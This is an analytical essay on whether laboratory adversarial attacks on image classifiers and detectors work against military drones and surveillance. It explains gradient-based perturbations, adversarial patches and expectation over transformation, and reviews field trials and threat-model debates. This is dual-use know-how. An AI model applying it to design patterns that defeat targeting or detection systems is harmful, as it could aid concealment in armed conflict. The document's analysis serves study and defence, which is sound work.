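# Whether laboratory adversarial attacks matter on real battlefields

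## What is an adversarial attack, and what would it have to do in a war?

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition system is a calculated change to an image, or to the object in front of the camera, that makes the system misread the image. Researchers have built such attacks for more than a decade, mostly on computers, and analysts disagree about what they would be worth in a war. In a 2022 study for the US research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than the academic literature implies. They argued that an enemy would need to know a great deal and that cheaper methods often achieve the same result. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an intruder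 already inside a computer network usually has easier ways to damage an AI system than an adversarial attack.

Others take the threat more seriously. Comiter's 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center put the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, rated attacks on the AI component of a system as high-consequence. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can be both damaging and hard to carry out, and most of the dispute is about how hard attacks are to carry out.

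### From an image to a score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A classifier is a model that takes in this grid and returns a score for each label it has learned, such as "truck" or "tank". The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel's number by a weight fixed during training and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the label is "truck", and if it is below zero, the label is "no truck". A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with simple non-linear steps between them. It may have millions of weights, but it still outputs scores.

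Armies mostly need a detector, because a drone's camera takes in a whole field and a truck could be anywhere in it. A detector finds objects, draws boxes around them and labels them. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, studies YOLOv3, a widely used detector. For each box, YOLOv3 produces a position and size, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 (the probability that the box holds any object) and a probability for each class. Software then discards the boxes that score below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a truck whose best box scores 0.6 counts as found. If an attack lowers that score to 0.4, the software discards the box and the truck goes undetected.

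### How the gradient moves the score

During training, a program works out for every weight which way a small adjustment would reduce the model's errors, nudges all the weights accordingly, and repeats. The list of those directions and their strengths is the gradient. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles swapped. The weights now stay fixed, and the gradient shows, for every pixel, whether a little more or a little less brightness would make the answer worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

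change to the image = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how wrong the model is on image x when the correct label is y, θ denotes the model's weights, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign keeps only whether each pixel's gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the model more wrong.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, a positive score means "truck", and a picture of a truck scores +2. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, from +2 to −1, so the classifier labels the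 picture "no truck". In an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.03 is about eight levels, which a person could easily miss.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moves by 0.03 in a direction chosen by coin toss, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03, a hundred times less than in a calculated attack. Grain and dirt also change a picture at random, unlike an adversarial example, which is an input changed by calculation so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong.

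Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the general rule as εmn, the change per pixel (ε) times the average size of a weight (m) times the number of pixels (n). The more pixels there are, the less each one has to change. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, their method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25. On a large neural network, a much smaller ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the label of a photograph. The field's standard example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change of this kind.

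Real networks, unlike the example, are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the direction of the attack and found more bends there than along random directions. This contradicts the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for their method, although the method still works. The arithmetic shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but explaining why a particular network fails is harder.

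Because of those bends, stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Van Lier and colleagues used this method to compute a single faint pattern, which changed no pixel by more than about eight brightness levels, and laid it over every frame of videos showing tanks, armoured carriers and civilian cars at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. One version, computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres, cut the detector's mean average precision (a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects) by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. Another version, computed from two vehicles, worked about as well against the other seven.

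That is a striking result against military targets, but the pattern was added to the video after the camera had recorded it. To do the same in a war, an attacker would need access to the enemy's camera or its data stream. This kind of attack is a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size, by a chosen mathematical measure, stays under a fixed limit. Researchers dispute whether any real attacker is bound by such limits.

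A soldier with a pot of paint can change only the objects in the scene. One way to do this is with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that is calculated to fool a model and goes on or near an object. Suppose that, in the linear example, the patch fills 4% of the picture, or 400 pixels. To shift the score by the same 3 points, each of those pixels has to change by 0.75, three-quarters of the way from black to white, and many would reach black or white before changing that much. Patches therefore tend to be large and garish, and anyone standing nearby can see them. Detectors are even harder to fool. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes, whereas a plain classifier gives only one answer.

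### What the attacker knows

Every calculation so far has assumed that the attacker has the target model's weights (its parameters). That assumption is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. NIST describes it as a way to test systems against the worst case. Van Lier and colleagues think an enemy is unlikely to get such access to a well-guarded military system, but they consider the possible damage severe enough to justify the study.

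In a black-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern without knowing the model's internals. One way to do this relies on query access, the ability to send inputs to the target model and see its answers. The attacker changes an image slightly, checks whether the model's score rises or falls, and uses the results to estimate the gradient. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the same interfaces as ordinary customers. That is clearly true for a commercial image-recognition service, but an enemy drone offers no such interface. The closest the attacker can get to a query result is seeing whether the drone hits the truck.

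The other way is to build or download a surrogate model, design a white-box attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the real target. When it does, the attack has transferred. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. This looks like the likelier route for an army that cannot query its enemy's software, and how well it works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

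### Hiding a real target or creating a false one

An army could use such an attack to hide a real target, so that the enemy's software detects nothing where there is a truck (a false negative). It could also use one to create a fake target, so that the software detects a truck where there is only a painted board (a false positive). Getting a military truck labelled as a civilian one counts as hiding it if the enemy's drone is programmed to ignore civilian vehicles.

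Hiding a truck is harder than creating a false target. The truck has to stay below the detector's confidence threshold in nearly every frame, whatever the drone's height and angle of approach. A false target only has to produce one detection above the threshold for long enough to attract a drone or an analyst's attention, and the attacker can choose where to put it and which way it faces. But that attention may lead someone to inspect it more closely. A person who zooms in will recognize a patterned board for what it is, whereas an inflatable tank may fool the person as well.

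Hiding and deception also do different kinds of damage. When hiding works, the other side learns nothing and has no reason to go back and check. False targets use up munitions and analysts' time, and Zhang and colleagues note that enough of them could force an army to ignore its own AI system. Their study, the sceptics' most detailed evidence, examined only hiding and left deception for later work.

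### Where armies use machine vision in 2026

Most public information about military machine vision comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it was supplied by officials and manufacturers with an interest in promoting the technology. Three uses stand out, and they differ in how much of the decision is left to people.

The most established use is holding a lock on a target in a drone's last seconds of flight. Jamming drove its adoption, because a drone that steers itself through the final approach can lose its radio link and still arrive. The pilot finds and marks the target, and the software then follows that part of the image and steers towards it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from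 10–20% to 70–80%. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones such as the Hornet that use this kind of lock against supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and puts the price of one company's cheapest guidance module at $150. Russian drones and missiles also keep guiding themselves after they lose contact with the operator, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

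Here a human chooses the target, and it may be impossible to change it once the link drops. A pattern that stops software from recognising a truck comes too late, because a person has already recognised it. The attack would have to make the software lose track of a target it is already following. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* similarly suggests that the paint is meant to keep drones from finding the trucks, rather than to disrupt their final approach.

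The second use is searching for targets. Software on the drone picks out likely targets and frames them on the pilot's screen. CSIS put its average range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions, and its range in the best conditions at two kilometres. One person quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026, for Radio Svoboda) says that the AI has already put a little square on the target from a kilometre away, when you may not even see it yourself.

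Sources disagree about how often the software also chooses the target by itself. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) says that every drone still needs at least one operator, and that cheap ones usually cannot hunt for targets because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. But Molfar and AIN cite Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets themselves, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports one such strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed account of a Ukrainian test in 2024 in which drones killed soldiers without human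 oversight. The safest reading is that a person still picks the target in the great majority of strikes, but that exceptions have begun to appear. A pattern that hides a truck from software is most useful in those exceptions, because no pilot is looking at the same picture.

The third use is sorting surveillance imagery, because far more video arrives than anyone can watch. Ukraine's battlefield-management software, Delta, has a module called Vezha that analyses drone footage as it comes in. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that AI detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. By that figure, about 30% already goes undetected, so an attacker can credit a calculated pattern only if it raises that share.

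People still make the formal decision in this case. In a Reuters interview, published by AsiaOne as *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), Tsvok warned that human decisions could eventually slow the system down, though Ukraine still follows the principle of keeping a human in the loop. The same article notes that pilots still fly most drones, so people see much of the video regardless of what the software reports. But where analysts look only at what the software has flagged, as in the scenario in Zhang and colleagues' study, they can catch false alarms but not a truck the software missed.

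### The conditions for a useful attack

Given all this, an attack has to do a good deal more than change a score on a researcher's computer. It has to meet five conditions:

1. **Enough knowledge.** The attacker must either know the enemy's model or have a surrogate close enough for the attack to transfer. Variety makes this harder. Tsvok counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use on the Ukrainian side of the front alone, and a truck driver cannot know which of them is overhead.

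2. **A pattern that survives outdoors.** The calculation assumes particular pixel values. Mud, shadow, distance and a cheap camera all alter them, and the enemy decides where the camera goes.

3. **An effect on the whole system.** A detector is one link in the perception pipeline, the full chain from sensors through detection, tracking and sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) to a human or automatic decision. If a heat camera or a bored analyst still finds the truck, the attack has failed, however low the detector's score went.

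4. **An advantage over cheaper means.** Smoke, nets, decoys and jamming need no knowledge of anyone's neural network, and several of them work on people too. A calculated pattern has to do better than these for the money, or add something on top of them. The bar is not always high, since a coat of paint costs little and a small gain might pay for it.

5. **A useful lifetime.** Once the enemy notices a pattern, its engineers can train a new model on pictures of it. The time from noticing to fielding that model is the retraining cycle, and the pattern has to earn back its cost before the cycle ends. Zhang and colleagues think the update itself is often trivial. How long the enemy takes to notice, they found, varies widely and depends partly on luck.

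## Does the standard laboratory threat model describe a real attacker?

Most researchers who study adversarial examples assume the same kind of attacker. This attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and may change it by a small fixed amount and no more. In symbols, for a model f and an image x whose correct label is y, the attacker has to find an altered image x′ such that

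f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The expression between the double bars is a norm, which reduces the whole change to a single number. The letter p indicates which norm the researchers chose, and ε is the largest value they allow. The formula doesn't include the attacker's budget or whether a bystander would notice anything odd. That makes the problem easy to study, but a soldier trying to hide a truck works under quite different limits.

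### What the limit measures

The most common measure of a change's size, L∞ ("L-infinity"), is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, L2, is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03 in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the change has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of √(10,000 × 0.03²), which is 3. If the attacker instead turns nine black pixels white, the L2 size is √9, again 3, but the L∞ size is 1, the largest possible. An L2 limit of 3 therefore permits both changes, while an L∞ limit of 0.03 permits only the faint one. A patch that changes 400 pixels by 0.75 each has an L2 size of 15 and breaks both limits.

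Neither number is a good measure of how much change a person sees. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is, for most pictures, a large change under any of these norms, though a person will hardly notice it. A moving drone's camera shifts the picture by more than that all the time.

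### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues had a larger complaint, which was that researchers justified this limit by appealing to security without asking which attacker would ever have to obey it. They sorted attackers by what actually constrains them:

| Setting | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a given input; a person must not be able to tell that it changed | None found |
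| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a given input; its content must survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Getting a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

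The standard laboratory problem comes closest to the top row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would fail unless the change was invisible, and found no convincing example. They accept that subtlety often helps, since it makes an attack easier to deny and delays its discovery. But an attacker who cannot keep a change invisible can usually go ahead with it anyway.

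They then went through the examples that other researchers often give. One is a stop sign with faint alterations that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another is a licence plate with a subtle pattern that a traffic camera misreads. The misreading may only lead to a human checking the photograph, so the driver would do better with a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in the picture, because a human can't read an overexposed plate either.

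Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a model can score well under the standard rules and still be easy to fool. The best-defended model for handwritten digits at that time had held up against every attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without access to its weights.

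Painting random stripes on a truck is roughly the military version of that experiment, but small pictures of digits are very different from drone video. The experimenters could also see the model's answer after every try, which a truck crew can't do.

An even easier method, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to change nothing and hope the model makes a mistake. By the Ukrainian detection figure, this already works for a Russian driver about 30% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and had earlier devised the fast gradient sign method, disagreed with his co-authors about what this implies. In a passage under his own name, he argued that the number of errors is usually irrelevant in security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. This objection is a good one for trucks, because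 a driver cannot choose to be among the 30% that are missed unless he has a pattern that reliably fools the detector.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) started from how people attack commercial systems. Several of the researchers worked in industry, including at Facebook's parent company Meta. They mainly argue that attackers want to beat the whole system, not just the model inside it, with as few resources as possible. Using gradients is rarely the way to do this, they argue, and they support their case with three case studies.

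A spammer who wants to post a forbidden image on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. These check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves like a normal user's, and only then what the post contains. The image classifiers that researchers like to attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and so learns little from a failed attempt.

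Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the wild. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined pages from a security company whose image-based software detects phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords). In July 2022 the software had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might conceivably be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The remaining 100 had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, odd lettering in company names, or no logo at all. Phishers have been using tricks like these successfully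 for decades.

This is good evidence that crude methods are common, but weaker evidence that calculated ones are absent. The sample contained only pages the software was unsure about, so it would have missed any adversarial example that made the software confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker used guesswork or calculation. The database has a similar gap, because people can report only the attacks they recognise. In a war, the side that knows about a successful attack also has good reason to keep it secret.

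The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked in a browser, so that seven detectors would not flag them. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 queries had the most efficient attack by the usual academic measure, but it had two people and submitted its final answer on day 42, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. Both relied on knowing web pages well. Query counts don't measure this human effort, which matters for the military case because an army can hire experts much more easily than it can query an enemy's drone.

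Later work has mostly repeated the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, again reports no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients, and calls blind changes more practical. However, an attacker can also produce an adversarial example without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how one might make random changes, keep whichever fools the model best, and repeat. Such an attack is still calculated, and it needs a model that returns answers, either the target or a surrogate.

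### What access do attackers have?

Apruzzese and colleagues looked at attackers' behaviour, but what the owners of AI systems let outsiders do also matters. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Judging by their answers, an outsider had the access needed for a white-box attack in only 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%. Almost half (48.1%) said that outsiders could not query their model at all.

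Companies that let outsiders send queries usually either allow very few or set no limit. About 15.5% of respondents allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven black-box attack papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison describe attacks that need a number of queries in that range. Such attacks would not work against a company that allows fewer than 100.

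In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found some respondents who met the assumptions of each of the six kinds of attack they studied, but they argue that researchers assume attackers have too much access. The survey's percentages do not carry over to armies, since the respondents come from fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and car-making. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs. Someone attacking an enemy drone is in much the same position, since only the drone's own side sees the outputs. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer for cases where the attacker gets no feedback from the model.

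### The case for worst-case testing

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), again including Goodfellow, make the best-known argument for the laboratory approach in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for researchers who test defences. They concede that the norm-bounded threat model is very limited and does not match real threats well, but they still think it is useful.

The standard threat model is useful partly because it measures how a model behaves at its worst, which ordinary testing cannot do. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately, and a researcher who does the same is much more likely to find it. A norm limit makes this search a precise problem with a numerical answer. *Adversarial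 Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly treats the measure as a simpler stand-in for worst-case behaviour in general.

A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the limit, ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied ε for defended models from a public ranking. On one standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On a set of larger photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞. The choice of norm also matters. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models and found that their worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their L∞ robustness. Scionis and colleagues propose measuring accuracy over a range of ε, which is clearly better than picking one value, but the attacker they model is still limited by a norm.

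*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) argues that a worst-case score treats a model the same whether one small change to an image would fool it or thousands would. One such change is enough for a laboratory attacker, who can set each pixel exactly. Someone painting a real object can't be that precise, so a model that thousands of changes would fool is a far easier target for them.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model which fails under a small norm limit will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions. This has to be true if the realistic attacker only has a larger limit, since every change that fits under a limit of 0.03 also fits under a limit of 0.3. But a truck crew can change the truck a great deal and the surrounding field not at all, so it can't make every change the laboratory attacker can.

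The linear classifier from the earlier example shows how the argument can break down. Its weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and a change of 0.03 to every pixel took the truck's score from +2 to −1, so it fails the laboratory test badly. Suppose the crew can repaint only 300 of the 10,000 pixels, all of them mid-grey to begin with. Even if it turns each one fully black or fully white, whichever lowers the score more, the score falls by only 300 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1.5. That leaves the truck at +0.5, and the classifier still finds it. Real detectors are not linear and may well be easier to fool with paint, but finding out requires tests with real paint.

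Passing a laboratory test is even weaker evidence of real-world robustness than failing one is of real-world vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that passes a norm-bounded test is not necessarily robust to realistic attacks, and the digit model that failed when its image backgrounds changed is an example. An army that tests its own drones this way can treat a failure as a reason to photograph painted vehicles in the field, but it should not clear the drones for use because they passed.

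Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, designers should assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues cite it in reply to critics who say that real attackers rarely know the model. A designer may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A detector's weights fit these conditions poorly, because replacing them means training a new model and installing it on every drone, and an enemy who recovers a drone may be able to read them.

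Apruzzese and colleagues reply that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are the likely ones. Both positions are reasonable, since they address different questions. Engineers can use Kerckhoffs' principle to decide what not to rely on, but a commander judging the danger to his drones also needs to know how likely it is that the enemy currently has the model's weights.

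The two camps have moved closer together. In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini told fellow researchers that the field had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems under realistic threat models. In 2025, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, still called for benchmarks closer to real use, but argued that most companies have no immediate need for robust models.

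### Who is looking at the truck?

A crew that wants to hide its truck has what Gilmer and colleagues call a payload to preserve, because the vehicle must still drive and carry its load. The

 painted pattern can be obvious unless people, and not just the software, will see it, in which case it also has to look innocent.

If a drone has lost its radio link and is searching for targets alone, the paint can be as conspicuous as the crew likes. The norm-bounded attacker is a poor model for this case, and the designer of a garish patch is a much better one. If software sorts surveillance video and analysts see only what it flags, conspicuous paint does no harm as long as it prevents detection. But one detection may be enough to show the truck to an analyst, and strange patterns make it plainly military, which is worse than no paint for a crew that hoped to pass as civilian.

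When a pilot also watches the video, as is still usual in Ukraine, the truck's crew has to consider whether a pattern that fools the software makes the truck easier for the pilot to see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software finds a plain truck 70% of the time and the pilot, working independently, finds it 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6), or 82%. If a conspicuous pattern cuts the software's rate to 30% but raises the pilot's to 80%, the combined chance becomes 1 − (0.7 × 0.2), or 86%. The truck is then slightly more likely to be found, even though the software's detection rate has more than halved. With these figures, the paint helps only if the pilot's rate stays below about 74%.

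The empty row in the table may even have a wartime example. An intruder who can alter an enemy's video feed might want a change that the operators cannot see, so that they keep trusting the feed when the software no longer detects tanks in it. The faint pattern that the TNO researchers laid over their videos would suit this purpose. The case is narrow, though, because an intruder with that much access could do damage in many simpler ways.

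The economic argument also changes when the attacker is an army. Spammers avoid laborious attacks partly because a single spam post earns almost nothing. Protecting a truck and its crew is worth far more, and an army that has paid for one good pattern can print it thousands of times. When a reviewer raised state-backed attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues answered that even states have limited resources. They do, but states can clearly carry out some attacks that would take too much effort for a spammer.

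Mass-printing one pattern makes an attack easier to recognise. Konstantin Berlin, who headed AI at the security company Sophos, argued in an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce that the optimisation is the easy part of an attack, and the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark. He bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. An army that printed the same pattern on a thousand trucks would give them a very obvious common mark. It could give every truck a different pattern, but then it would have to check that each one works.

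## Do attacks that work on a computer still work outdoors?

Earlier experiments had shown that a printed adversarial example could still fool a model when photographed from close up and almost straight on. A camera on a moving car, however, sees a sign from many distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) measured how this variation affects attacks and argued that nobody needed to worry about doctored stop signs.

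### Stop signs from two distances

They altered photographs of stop signs by three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For such a small sign, that is like seeing a real one from a few metres away. They then ran YOLO, an early member of the YOLOv3 family, on the new photographs. At 0.5 metres YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack no longer made a difference. (A detector that misses 72% of ordinary signs does leave an attacker little to gain.)

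They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with the detector running. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got it right in all the others.

Distance weakens an attack because it blurs fine detail. Suppose an attacker paints a checkerboard whose squares alternately lighten and darken the surface by the same amount, and each square fills exactly one camera pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel takes in two lighter and two darker squares, and the changes cancel out. Coarse patterns survive distance better. One attack that Lu and colleagues calculated against a traffic-sign classifier had a coarser pattern and worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5.

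They admitted that their attack on the detector was poorly aimed, because it tried to lower every number the detector produced, including the box coordinates. They also left open whether anyone could make an example that fools a model from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over transformation

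An answer came the same year from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, builds the changes of view into the calculation. The attacker first decides which distances, angles, lighting conditions and camera errors to allow for, and then searches for a single pattern that works well on average across all of them. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered surface x′ that maximises

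E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

Here T is the chosen range of viewing conditions, t is one of those conditions, and t(x′) is the picture the camera would take of the altered object, x′, under it. P is the probability that the model assigns to y′, the wrong label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many draws of t. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, x, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A truck crew that doesn't care how its truck looks can set λ to zero.

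For solid objects, the program works on a 3D model. It picks 40 random views, renders the object in each, averages the gradient over all of them, adjusts the colours slightly and repeats with some new views. A fine checkerboard doesn't help the attack in distant views, so the program tends to produce features that work in most views.

A physical object can fool an image classifier from many viewing angles. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten.

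The method does much less to address changes in distance. The calculation varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas a drone that closes from 300 metres to 30 changes its distance by a factor of ten. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a bigger change to the surface. A crew free to use garish paint could accept a bigger change, but it would still have to guess what range to allow for.

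Detectors were also harder to fool than classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of two standard detectors on another team's stop signs, which had fooled a classifier from various positions. Neither detector was fooled. The other team had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene first.

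### A Jeep in the desert

Five years later, Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied the question in a military scenario. American forces search for a single valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. Analysts have time to look at only a small percentage of the data, so software searches it and people confirm what it finds. The enemy tries to make the software miss the object. The study covered only this kind of hiding because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

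To test the cameras, the team took a Jeep Wrangler to a desert property in California and hired a drone photographer to film it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). The 22 video sequences included glare from the sun, dust clouds and trees that partly hid the Jeep. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

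The trial used three versions of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN. The team trained one on satellite images, one on pictures taken from aircraft and one on drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. All the patches were white-box attacks, the best case for an attacker.

On a computer, pasting the larger patch into test images cut the Humvee model's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 and the aircraft model's from 0.45 to zero. The satellite model scored only 0.05 without a patch, so its score could not fall much. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero for all three models.

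That description is misleading for the Humvee model. Its average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Precision also falls when a model draws boxes around things that aren't there, and the patches produced many such boxes. These false detections could waste an analyst's time, but they would not hide a vehicle.

For the outdoor test, Zhang and colleagues printed patches four feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They report that the patches disturbed the models at low altitude. At 100 feet (30 metres), for example, the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above roughly that height, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

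Hartnett and colleagues judge the same trial more harshly, saying they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two accounts seem to differ mainly in what they count as an effect. The design was supposed to fill the patch with false detections and suppress real ones nearby. Two boxes on one Jeep achieve neither aim, and they don't hide the Jeep.

The team then looked for the cause. The prints did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing was not the problem. The patches also worked when the team pasted them digitally into the desert footage, which suggests that the scenery was not the cause either. The most likely explanation was scale. In the satellite images one pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across. The print was 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller. In one digital test,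 shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting this weakness by running the detector on enlarged and shrunken copies of each image.

The Jeep trial is good evidence that a patch designed with little regard for distance will fail in the field, but weaker evidence about an attacker who plans for distance. Only one patch used expectation over transformation, and it did no better than the others, but its size was varied only between half and double, which is far less than a 40-fold mismatch. The patches were also the wrong kind for hiding the Jeep, as Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge. A patch that attracts false detections still reveals where the vehicle is, and the patches were mounted on the Jeep because that was a convenient way to film them against many backgrounds.

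They suspect that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, though they call this conjecture.

### Cars that did become harder to detect

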